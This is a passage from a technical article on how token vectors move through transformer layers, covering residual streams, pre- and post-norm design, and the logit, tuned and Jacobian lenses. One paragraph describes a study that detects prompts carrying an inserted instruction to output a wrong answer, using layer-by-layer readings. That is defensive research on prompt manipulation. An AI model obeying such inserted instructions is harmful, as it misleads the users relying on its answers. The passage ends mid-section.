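# Encoding walks: how a token's vector moves through the layers of a transformer

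## What an encoding walk is and the layers it passes through

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a row of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and then revises every vector at each of a series of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. Each vector starts with a value that depends almost entirely on its token, and it has a new value after every layer. *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* (Singh, 2023) treats this series of values as a path through space and calls it the encoding walk. Recording the path requires little more than the model's weights and a few lines of code, but interpreting it is harder and depends on what each layer does to the vector.

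### From text to token vector

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the unfinished sentence "Thanks for all the" as an example. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the book's illustration, the four numbers are 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model stores an embedding matrix $E$ with one row of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary entry, so the token vector for "the" is row 2224 in every text where it occurs. Every later vector on the path has the same width $d$, which was 512 in the original transformer.

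Attention, the operation that mixes positions, does not account for word order by itself, so designers supply order separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines to each token vector. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced a Google model of the same name that adds a position vector and another vector marking which of two input passages the token belongs to. In both models, the vector that enters the first layer therefore already differs slightly from the token vector. T5, another Google model, adds nothing at the input. It instead adds a learned number to each attention score, with one number for each range of distances between two tokens (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). A path through T5 therefore starts exactly at a row of the embedding matrix.

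The vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ is $x_i^0$, and the vector at that position after layer $\ell$ is $x_i^\ell$. Hidden states are the vectors that a layer or one of its parts outputs.

### Inside one layer

A layer has two sublayers. Attention comes first. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to give a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

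The inner product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

For "the" in the example, the query is compared with four keys, including the token's own, and the result is a weighted average of four value vectors. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the width of queries and keys, because inner products grow with width. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients are very small.

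Models run several such heads side by side, each with its own three matrices. The original had eight, with queries, keys and values 64 numbers wide. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix, $W^O$, which restores the width $d$. Singh's appendix works through an equivalent form that is more convenient for thinking about movement. Cut $W^O$ into one slice per head, and the attention output becomes a plain sum:

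$$a_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h \; x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

At position $i$, attention contributes a weighted sum of the vectors at all the positions it draws on, after each has gone through a fixed linear map. The weights, unlike the maps, depend on the text.

The second sublayer is a small feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

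In the original transformer, the feed-forward network expanded each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and reduced the result back to 512. The network's weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer. It processes each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another.

A residual connection adds each sublayer's output to its input, so a running sum builds up at each position from layer to layer. Jurafsky and Martin call this sum the residual stream, a term they take from Elhage and colleagues (2021), and describe the sublayers as reading from it and adding back to it.

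The last ingredient is layer normalisation, which puts a vector on a standard scale:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own $d$ components, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a gain and an offset learned for each coordinate. Before the gain and offset, every normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever its original length. T5 uses a simpler version that only rescales and has no offset.

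### Normalising before or after

Models differ in where the normalisation sits, and for anyone following a vector up the stack the difference is large. With $X$ for the vectors at all positions, a pre-norm layer normalises, computes and then adds:

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad x_i' = y_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(y_i))$$

A post-norm layer computes, adds and then normalises:

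$$y_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(X)), \qquad x_i' = \mathrm{LN}(y_i + \mathrm{FFN}(y_i))$$

In the pre-norm form no normalisation ever touches the running sum itself, only the copy that goes into a sublayer. The whole stack of $L$ layers then collapses into one line, with $a_i^\ell$ and $f_i^\ell$ for the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $\ell$:

$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a_i^\ell + f_i^\ell\right)$$

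In a pre-norm model, a token's path is its starting vector plus a series of steps, so the starting vector is still part of the sum after the last layer. This sum can reach any length, so the model applies one extra layer normalisation to it before the prediction. Post-norm models rescale the sum twice in every layer, so how much the starting vector contributes to the final one depends on all the rescalings in between. The term "residual stream" therefore fits them only loosely.

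The original transformer and BERT are post-norm, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out. T5 is pre-norm: Raffel and colleagues normalise the input of each sublayer and then add the residual. OpenAI's GPT models changed between versions. Devlin and colleagues describe the first GPT as nearly identical to the smaller BERT apart from what attention may draw on, which makes it post-norm, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 are pre-norm. (Xiong and colleagues list GPT-2 among the post-norm models in their introduction, but OpenAI's released code for it normalises before each sublayer.)

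Training problems prompted the change. Xiong and colleagues showed that a post-norm network has large gradients near its output at the start of training, so it needs a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises slowly from almost zero. Their post-norm model for German-to-English translation scored 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up. Jurafsky and Martin call pre-norm the most common form today, but *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) suggests that post-norm may have modelling advantages because it relies less on the residual connections. *Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (2023) reports going back to post-norm in a T5-like model because it usually did better on later tasks.

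### From the last vector to a prediction

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$u = \mathrm{LN}(x_i^L)\,U, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(u)$$

(A post-norm model has already normalised the vector and skips that step here.) In the example, the final vector at "the" yields a probability for every possible next token, including "fish". Many models use tied embeddings, which means that $U$ is the transpose of the embedding matrix, $U = E^\top$. The original transformer and T5 both do this. Other models learn $U$ separately. With tied embeddings, the score of "fish" is the inner product of the final vector with the token vector of "fish", so the model predicts by comparing a hidden state with the rows of the same matrix that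 supplied the token vector at the start of the path.

That inner product is one of three measures of closeness in common use:

$$a \cdot b = \sum_k a_k b_k, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad \lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}$$

The inner product scales with the length of either vector. Cosine similarity divides out both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors and ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. The three measures are related by $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2\,a\cdot b$, and they rank the candidates in the same order if all the candidates have the same length.

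When the vectors differ in length, the three measures can each pick a different token. Suppose a hidden state is $(1, 0)$ and the candidate tokens are $A = (3, 3)$, $B = (0.9, 0.3)$ and $C = (2.5, 0)$. The inner product picks $A$ (3, against 0.9 for $B$ and 2.5 for $C$), cosine picks $C$, which points in the same direction as the hidden state, and Euclidean distance picks $B$, which is about 0.32 away. "The nearest token" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the measure. The inner product is the best-justified choice at the output, because the model uses it there. Researchers who compare hidden states with each other often prefer cosine and Euclidean distance. *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) computes both, layer by layer, between the states that two versions of a prompt produce.

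### Encoders and decoders

Transformers come in three families, which differ in which positions attention may draw on and in what training demands of the final vectors.

BERT is encoder-only, and attention at every position covers the whole text, to the left and to the right. Predicting a token the model can already see would be trivial, so Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random as targets. They replaced 80% of those with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The model must predict the original token at each chosen position from the final vector there. The other 85% of positions have no token to predict, so BERT is not trained to reconstruct its whole input, as Devlin and colleagues state explicitly.

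GPT-style models are decoder-only. Attention at position $i$ covers only positions 1 to $i$, because the model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. The final vector at position $i$ is used to predict the token at position $i+1$. The model makes a prediction at each of the four positions in "Thanks for all the", and during training all four count toward the loss.

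The original transformer and T5 are encoder-decoders, which have two stacks of layers. The encoder takes in the whole input, and every token can attend to every other. The decoder produces the output one token at a time, and its self-attention is limited to the output so far. Each decoder layer also has a third sublayer, cross-attention, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's final vectors. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", T5's decoder has to produce "Das ist gut." Only the decoder's final vectors go to the unembedding. The encoder's final vectors have no target tokens, so training shapes them only through their effect on the decoder's output.

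### The encoding walk and the decoding walk

Singh's definition, in section 2.2 of the preprint, treats each layer as a function that takes in the vectors at all $T$ positions and gives back one vector per position:

$$x_t^\ell = f_t^\ell\left(x_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, x_T^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Singh treats the successive layer outputs at one position as a single moving vector. The encoding walk at position $t$ is the sequence $x_t^0, x_t^1, \ldots, x_t^L$, from the token vector to the output of the last layer. A model with 12 layers gives a walk of 13 points, or 25 if we count the state after each sublayer. Despite the name, decoders also have an encoding walk at every position. In a decoder, each layer computes its output at position $t$ only from inputs up to and including $t$.

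Describing an encoding walk as one vector moving is a convention. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, linked to the previous one by its position and, above all, by the residual connection. The convention also assumes that vectors from different layers belong to a common space, where they can be meaningfully compared. Singh argues that they do, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

The walks at different positions are not independent either, since attention at one position draws on others. In a decoder, no position draws on a later one, so adding "fish" to the end of the example leaves the four existing walks unchanged. In BERT, adding a word to the input can change every walk in the text.

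If the hidden states are laid out in a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, an encoding walk goes up one column. Singh's decoding walk is the sequence of the decoder's final vectors, $x_1^L, x_2^L, \ldots, x_t^L$, and goes along the top row as the text grows. Each of its points is the end of one encoding walk in the decoder.

The weights and the text fully determine an encoding walk, but the decoding walk involves chance because the model usually samples each new token from its probabilities. Singh describes the decoding walk as a random walk in which every step depends on the whole path so far. No operation turns one point of the decoding walk into the next. The final vector at "the" goes only to the unembedding. If the sampled token is "fish", a new column starts from the token vector of "fish", and attention in that column draws on the lower layers of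 the earlier columns. A smooth-looking curve through the top row would therefore reflect the text as much as the network.

The name "encoding walk" comes from a preprint whose only author, Singh, worked at Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism-detection software. Singh had presented an early version of the idea in a talk in 2021. The preprint draws on experiments with about 15 models, which have between 70 million and 13 billion parameters and are small by present standards. The term has not caught on, and later researchers mostly write "trajectory". Manson, for instance, uses "residual stream trajectory" and "token trajectories" for the same sequence of vectors from layer to layer.

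## Recording a walk and reading its points as tokens

An encoding walk in the original transformer is a list of vectors of 512 numbers each, which people can't interpret just by looking at them. Researchers usually describe each vector by the tokens whose embedding vectors are closest to it. This requires no training or labelled data, because the embedding matrix already holds a vector of the same width for each token.

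### The procedure

1. Choose a text and a position $i$ in it. Note the token at that position and, for a decoder, the token that follows it.
2. Run the text through the model once. Save the vector at position $i$ before the first layer, after each attention sublayer and after each feed-forward sublayer. A model with $L$ layers gives $2L+1$ vectors, or $3L+1$ for a decoder with cross-attention.
3. Choose the raw trace (the saved vectors as they are) or the normalised trace (the same vectors after layer normalisation).
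4. Compute how close each saved vector $h$ is to every row $e_v$ of the embedding matrix, by inner product, cosine similarity or Euclidean distance.
5. List the five or ten closest tokens for each saved vector. Also record the ranks of the input token and the next token, even if they are far down the list.
6. Plot the lists or the ranks against depth.

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so one walk has 97 points. Each point is a vector of 1,600 numbers, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so comparing every point with every token takes about 8 billion multiplications. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds.

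Step 3 can change the result. It is a choice only in pre-norm models, since a post-norm model normalises every state before passing it on. Singh plots normalised traces. His plot for a T5 encoder starts with the token vector, continues with the normalised input to each layer and ends with the stack's output after its final normalisation. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) plots GPT-2's layer outputs after normalisation but before the learned gain.

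Both choices are defensible. A layer's own normalisation gives the vector that the layer receives, but each layer has a different gain, so neighbouring points of the trace are not quite on the same scale. Using one normalisation throughout avoids this, but the trace then contains vectors that no middle layer uses. Mixing conventions by accident is worse. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for instance, returns GPT-2's last hidden state after the final normalisation and the earlier ones before it, so a plot made straight from its output can jump at the last layer just because the normalisation changed.

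### The nearest token depends on the measure

The three measures can give different tokens, so each can be misleading in its own way on a recorded walk. For example, suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with the vectors river = (3, 0), bank = (1, 1) and money = (0, 2), and the hidden state is (2, 1.5).

| Token | Inner product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 6 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
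| bank | 3.5 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| money | 3 | 0.60 | 2.06 |

The closest match to the state is "river" by inner product, but "bank" by cosine or distance. "River" has the largest inner product because its vector is long, even though it points about 37 degrees away from the state, while "bank" points only about 8 degrees away.

This can go wrong at the first point of a walk. Suppose the state is still the token vector of "bank", whose inner product is 2 with itself and 3 with "river". The procedure would then list "river" as the nearest token, even though the vector has not moved. Cosine and Euclidean distance can't produce this error.

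Euclidean distance has a different problem. If the state doubles in length to (4, 3), its direction stays the same, but "river" becomes the closest token, at 3.16 against 3.61 for "bank". Lengthening the state scales up its inner product with every token but doesn't change the token vectors' lengths, so as the state grows, the ranking by distance approaches the ranking by inner product. The running sum in a pre-norm model can grow with depth, so in a raw trace the Euclidean neighbour may change even when the direction doesn't.

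The learned gain can also determine which token a point is read as. A gain of 0.5 on the first coordinate and 2 on the second turns the original state into (1, 3). The largest inner product is then 6, for "money", compared with 4 for "bank" and 3 for "river".

Singh measures similarity by the inner product and expects it to agree with the angle between vectors because layer normalisation evens out their lengths. But layer normalisation acts on hidden states, and the disagreement in the example comes from the lengths of the token vectors. Both the inner product and the cosine are worth recording, because if they give different tokens, the difference is due to the token vectors' lengths.

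### Do all hidden states lie in one space?

Step 4 assumes that a vector from the middle of the stack can be compared with a row of the embedding matrix. Singh's proposition is that every vector of width $d$ that enters or leaves a layer, sublayer or normalisation is an embedding vector in the same sense as the token vectors. He argues that four of the model's operations would be incoherent unless each coordinate had the same meaning throughout the model. Residual connections add vectors from different layers, the output layer compares the final vector with the token vectors, cross-attention passes the encoder's final vectors to every decoder layer, and each attention sublayer adds up the outputs of its heads.

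Most of these reasons are weak. Cross-attention multiplies the encoder's vectors by learned key and value matrices, which can convert one coordinate system into another. Adding the heads' outputs requires a shared coordinate system only within a single layer. The comparison at the output constrains only the final vector.

That leaves the residual sum, but vectors can be added whatever their numbers stand for. Suppose layer 2 adds 1 to coordinate 7 for plural nouns, and layer 5 then subtracts it and uses the same coordinate to mark questions. Every sum is well defined, and training can fit layers 3 and 6 to use coordinate 7 correctly, but the coordinate has no single meaning. The residual connection guarantees only that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum, in the same direction, until a later layer cancels it.

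nostalgebraist makes a similar point with rotations. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out GPT-2's exact computation. No information would be lost, but the intermediate vectors would make no sense when compared with the token vectors. He gives two reasons why real models tend not to do this. A layer with a residual connection leaves its input unchanged unless it learns to do otherwise, and training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Under such a penalty many small changes are cheaper than one large one: if the size of a weight stands for the size of a change, a single change of 1 costs 1, while ten changes of 0.1 cost 0.1 in total. So a common coordinate system is a tendency that training encourages, and how far it holds is an empirical matter for each model.

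Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the layers of Pythia 12B, an openly available decoder with 12 billion parameters. They used the covariance of each layer's hidden states, which records which coordinates vary together and how strongly. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the similarity between two layers fell smoothly with the distance between them. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, the only one whose output the model itself compares with the vocabulary. The coordinates are therefore nearly the same in neighbouring layers but differ between the bottom and the top of the stack.

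Singh also infers that all layers work at the same level of abstraction, contrary to the usual view that higher layers represent more abstract things. This doesn't follow even if his premise is true, because vectors that can be read in the same coordinate system can still contain different information at different layers. For example, one layer could store a word's identity and a later one the paragraph's topic, both as directions in the same space.

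### The logit lens

The best-known way of reading intermediate states is nostalgebraist's logit lens. In a pre-norm model, the final vector is the state after any layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the state itself:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_i^\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(x_i^\ell)\,U$$

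A softmax then gives the probabilities that the model would assign if the remaining layers added nothing. With tied embeddings, this is the same as the recording procedure with a normalised trace, the model's final normalisation applied to every point, and the inner product as the measure.

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In GPT-2 the lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Somewhat higher, the top token was often of the right kind, and the distribution then approached the final one fairly smoothly. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer gave "oreceptor" before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" the middle layers favoured "million", and the final choice was a comma, although the text goes on with "billion". In most cases the eventual top choice already ranked high by the middle of the network.

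A correction to the post shows that the choice of summary matters. The first plots gave the top token at each layer and the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between each layer's distribution and the final one. nostalgebraist concluded from these plots that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once. Two commenters suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead. With that measure, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. A list of the top ten tokens would miss this, which is the reason for the second half of step 5.

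The lens did worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues report that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a variant that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

Belrose and colleagues also tested the logit lens for bias. They averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and compared that average with the model's own average at the output. If the intermediate distributions were unbiased early estimates of the final one, the two averages should match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the output averages of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. The logit lens therefore favours certain tokens whatever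 the text, so finding one of them at the top of a list is weak evidence about the state.

### A learned map for each layer

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes and add one correction for each. The first is that later layers may contribute something other than zero on average. If every text receives roughly the same addition further up, leaving it out shifts every reading in the same way. A learned constant vector $b_\ell$ puts it back. The other cause is the drift in coordinates, which a learned $d \times d$ matrix $A_\ell$ corrects. Together they make the tuned lens:

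$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix and constant. Training starts from the identity matrix and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards.

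On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens at the same depth, with far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only slightly worse predictions, and the predictions worsened as the covariances of the two layers became less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 in Pythia 12B). This supports the drift explanation and undermines a strict reading of Singh's proposition, since a single fixed space would not need a different matrix for each layer. But an affine map was enough, so the states at different depths seem to hold much the same kind of information in different coordinates.

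The maps also worked on a retrained model. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B did almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. It did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on a general text corpus, and the two lenses did not differ significantly on a set of conversations.

In one application, Belrose and colleagues used the whole sequence of readings to detect prompts with an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer. On nine tasks, they recorded the probabilities that Pythia 12B gave to the candidate answers at every layer, with and without the instruction. An outlier detector trained only on normal prompts separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on five tasks. But a standard detector using the hidden state at a single middle layer matched it on those five and clearly beat it on two others, so the experiment gives little reason to think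 that the path contains information missing from one well-chosen point.

A map trained towards the output will rank the final token higher if an early state contains any signal that helps to guess it, whether or not the model has computed anything like that token yet. Belrose and colleagues checked part of this problem by erasing directions from the hidden states, and found that the directions that matter most to the lens also tend to matter to the model. But a direction can pass that test and still give a misleading reading at an early layer.

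### Models with separate input and output vectors

With tied embeddings, "close to *river*" means the same at the bottom and the top of the stack. In an untied model, the row of $E$ and the column of $U$ for "river" are separate vectors, and the architecture doesn't require them to be similar.

Each state then has two lists of neighbours. The first ranks the rows of $E$ by closeness to the state, which indicates what the state has in common with an incoming token. The second ranks the columns of $U$ by their score with the state. This is the logit lens, and it gives the prediction that the state would produce. At the start of the walk, the first list has the input token at distance zero, while the second may not contain it at all. In a model with no layers, the second list would contain the tokens that usually follow the input token, because the model would have to predict the next token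 from $x_i^0\,U$ alone, and training would make each token's row of $E$ score highest with the columns of its usual successors. Tied embeddings can't do this properly because the inner product is symmetric. Normalisation aside, "York" would score exactly as high after "New" as "New" after "York".

Tying may also account for the odd result with BLOOM and OPT 125M. Both models tie their embeddings, so the lens will return the input token for any state that is still close to its starting vector. In an untied model a state that had moved just as little would give some other token, and the two plots would look very different for the same amount of movement. Comparisons of logit-lens plots between models need this information, and it is easy to overlook. Singh's second reason for a common space also disappears, since an untied model never compares its final vector with the input token vectors.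 (He does note that the argument relies on tying, which he describes as the usual case.)

### Which states can be put into words

The logit lens assumes that the later layers add nothing, and the tuned lens learns whatever map best predicts the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a third approach, which measures what a state does to later outputs. The authors work at the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented the work in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens uses the matrix

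$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^L}{\partial x_t^\ell}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Each entry of $J_\ell$ is the average change in one number of a final vector per small change in one number of the state at layer $\ell$. The average is over positions $t$, the same and all later positions $t'$, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The lens multiplies a state by this matrix, then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding. Its top tokens are those that the state makes more likely, immediately or later in the text, on average over many contexts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

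The three lenses can give different readings of the same computation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a colour by first identifying a planet that the prompt didn't name. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that is neither in the text nor the answer itself. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens ranked it lowest overall. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. A lens that predicts the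 final output well can therefore be poor at showing the intermediate steps.

Their measurements also cast doubt on the tuned lens's advantage in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the learned matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all the difference from the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. If that holds for other models, a sensible-looking early prediction from a tuned lens may be mostly the average prediction.

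In Sonnet 4.5, readable content appeared between about 38% and 92% of the depth. Below that range the lists were mostly noise, and above it they shifted to the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list at about 71% of the depth, 42 followed a little later, and the answer 49 came in the last layers. The most abstract words appeared in the middle layers and gave way to concrete output in the late layers. This counts against Singh's claim that the level of abstraction stays constant, but it doesn't fit a steady climb in abstraction either.

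Lists of words describe only a small part of each vector. At a typical position in the readable band, about 25 of the lens's token directions were active above chance, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states. The rest includes information that the model uses. For example, Sonnet 4.5 could continue a text with fixed-width lines and break them at about the right place, but no number tokens appeared in the lists while it did this. When it was given the same text and asked directly how long a line was, numbers appeared at many positions. A concept missing from the list may therefore still be present in the state, in a form the lens doesn't detect.

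Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, if at all, and that some lists make no sense to anyone. The early layers may be unreadable because of the model itself or because the lens fails there. As a partial check that didn't use the lens, the researchers replaced a country's token vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and followed the resulting state up through the layers. In early layers, the state's position between the two pure cases changed gradually as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth, it jumped from one side to the other. So something does change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a better lens could put some of the earlier layers' content into words.

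The evidence comes from a company studying its own models, whose weights are not public, on prompts that the team wrote. Others can use the company's published code to repeat the work on open models. The readings don't depend on the title's comparison with theories of human consciousness, which is a separate claim.

### Closeness by accident and by a shared direction

Every state has a nearest token, even a state unrelated to any token. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1600} = 0.025$. Among 50,257 random directions, the best match to a given state will have a cosine of about 0.11. A top token with a cosine of 0.1 is therefore no evidence that the state is related to that token.

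The problem is worse for real hidden states, which are not random directions. If every state contains the same large component, all of them look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that in the top layer of GPT-2, the hidden states of two randomly chosen words had an average cosine close to 1, so high similarity between states from that layer was almost uninformative until he subtracted this baseline.

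The effect on token lists depends on which side has the shared component. Write a state as $h = m + r$, where $m$ is the average over many texts. Then

$$h\cdot e_v = m\cdot e_v + r\cdot e_v$$

and the first term gives each token a fixed bonus that is independent of the text. The same few tokens will turn up everywhere, much like the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured. If the token vectors have a common component instead, it adds the same amount to every token's inner product with $h$ and leaves the ranking alone, but it can still change the ranking by cosine.

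The outlier coordinates in Pythia 12B are a more recent example of a few directions dominating a comparison. Unlike those in Ethayarajh's case, they vary widely between states, so subtracting the average doesn't remove them. The researcher has to leave them out or rescale each coordinate by its spread.

Centring removes the constant part by averaging each layer's hidden states over many texts and positions and subtracting the result before any comparison. A useful second check is a random-token baseline, which measures how much closer the state is to its input token than to a few hundred tokens drawn at random. Random tokens with about the same frequency as the input token are better still, since common and rare tokens may have vectors of different lengths. Gurnee and colleagues use similar controls throughout. They subtract the average over 100 other concepts when they extract a concept's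 vector, and count a direction as active only if it improves the description of a state more than random directions do.

The layers receive uncentred vectors, so centring is suitable for judging closeness but not for reproducing the computation. Later layers may rely on the average as a constant offset, and Belrose and colleagues note from earlier work that removing an outlier direction can badly damage a model's performance.

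### Flattening the path into a picture

Plots of walks usually show two or three dimensions out of hundreds. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and keeps the first few. It is a linear projection that can only shrink distances, so groups that are clearly apart in the plot are also apart in the full space, but points that coincide in the plot may be far apart along a direction it leaves out. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, report that attention outputs and feed-forward outputs form clearly separate groups across the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa models. A linear plot is better evidence for a separation like this than for an overlap. A claim that a walk "returns" to its input token because the two points overlap in the plot would need to be checked in the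 full space.

The results of PCA also depend on which vectors it is fitted to. PCA fitted to the whole vocabulary keeps the directions that distinguish tokens and may drop the ones along which the walk moves. If raw hidden states have outlier coordinates like those in Pythia 12B, PCA fitted to them will mostly show those coordinates.

PCA can also produce a smooth curve from a random path. If a path consists of many independent random steps in a space of very high dimension, the $k$-th principal component of its points holds a share of about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Plotted against each other, these two components trace a parabola. A smooth curve is therefore not proof of simple structure, even when two components hold three quarters of the variance. One test is to shuffle the order of the steps, add them up again from the same starting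 vector and repeat the plot. If the curve remains, it does not depend on the order of the layers.

UMAP, which Singh used for his three-dimensional plots of encoding walks, offers even fewer guarantees. It builds a network of near neighbours and computes a layout meant to keep neighbours together. The distances between clusters, the length of a step and the straightness of a path may all be products of the layout, which can also change with the settings and the random starting point. Singh fitted his map of token vectors with the negative inner product as the distance, so it has the same problem described earlier. Under that measure the closest vector to "bank" is "river", and the map may place a token near others only because their vectors are long.

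## Why residual connections and normalisation keep a vector near its start

Each sublayer of a transformer adds a vector to the one already at a token's position. If the added vector is short compared with the existing one, it can't change the direction much, whatever the model has learned. Some of the persistence in an encoding walk therefore follows from the addition itself. The amount depends on the added vectors' relative length and direction, and normalisation affects both.

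### How far one addition can turn a vector

Let $x$ be the vector at a position and $a$ the addition. Write $r = \lVert a\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$ for the relative size of the addition and $\varphi$ for the angle between the two. Then

$$x\cdot(x+a) = \lVert x\rVert^2(1 + r\cos\varphi), \qquad \lVert x+a\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2(1 + 2r\cos\varphi + r^2)$$

and dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

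$$\cos(x,\,x+a) = \frac{1 + r\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\varphi + r^2}}$$

For an addition at right angles, $\cos\varphi = 0$ and the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. With $r = 0.3$ the cosine is 0.96, a turn of about 17°. When $r$ is below 1, the largest possible turn occurs at $\cos\varphi = -r$ and gives a cosine of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For $r = 0.3$ this is 0.954, only slightly more of a turn than the right-angle addition produces. An addition of that size pointing along the vector or directly against it changes only the vector's length. An addition can turn a vector by more than 90° only if it is longer than the vector.

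Unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a natural reference case is a series of additions that are each at right angles to everything before them. After $n$ of them, the cosine with the start is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+nr^2}} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{(1+r^2)^{n/2}}$$

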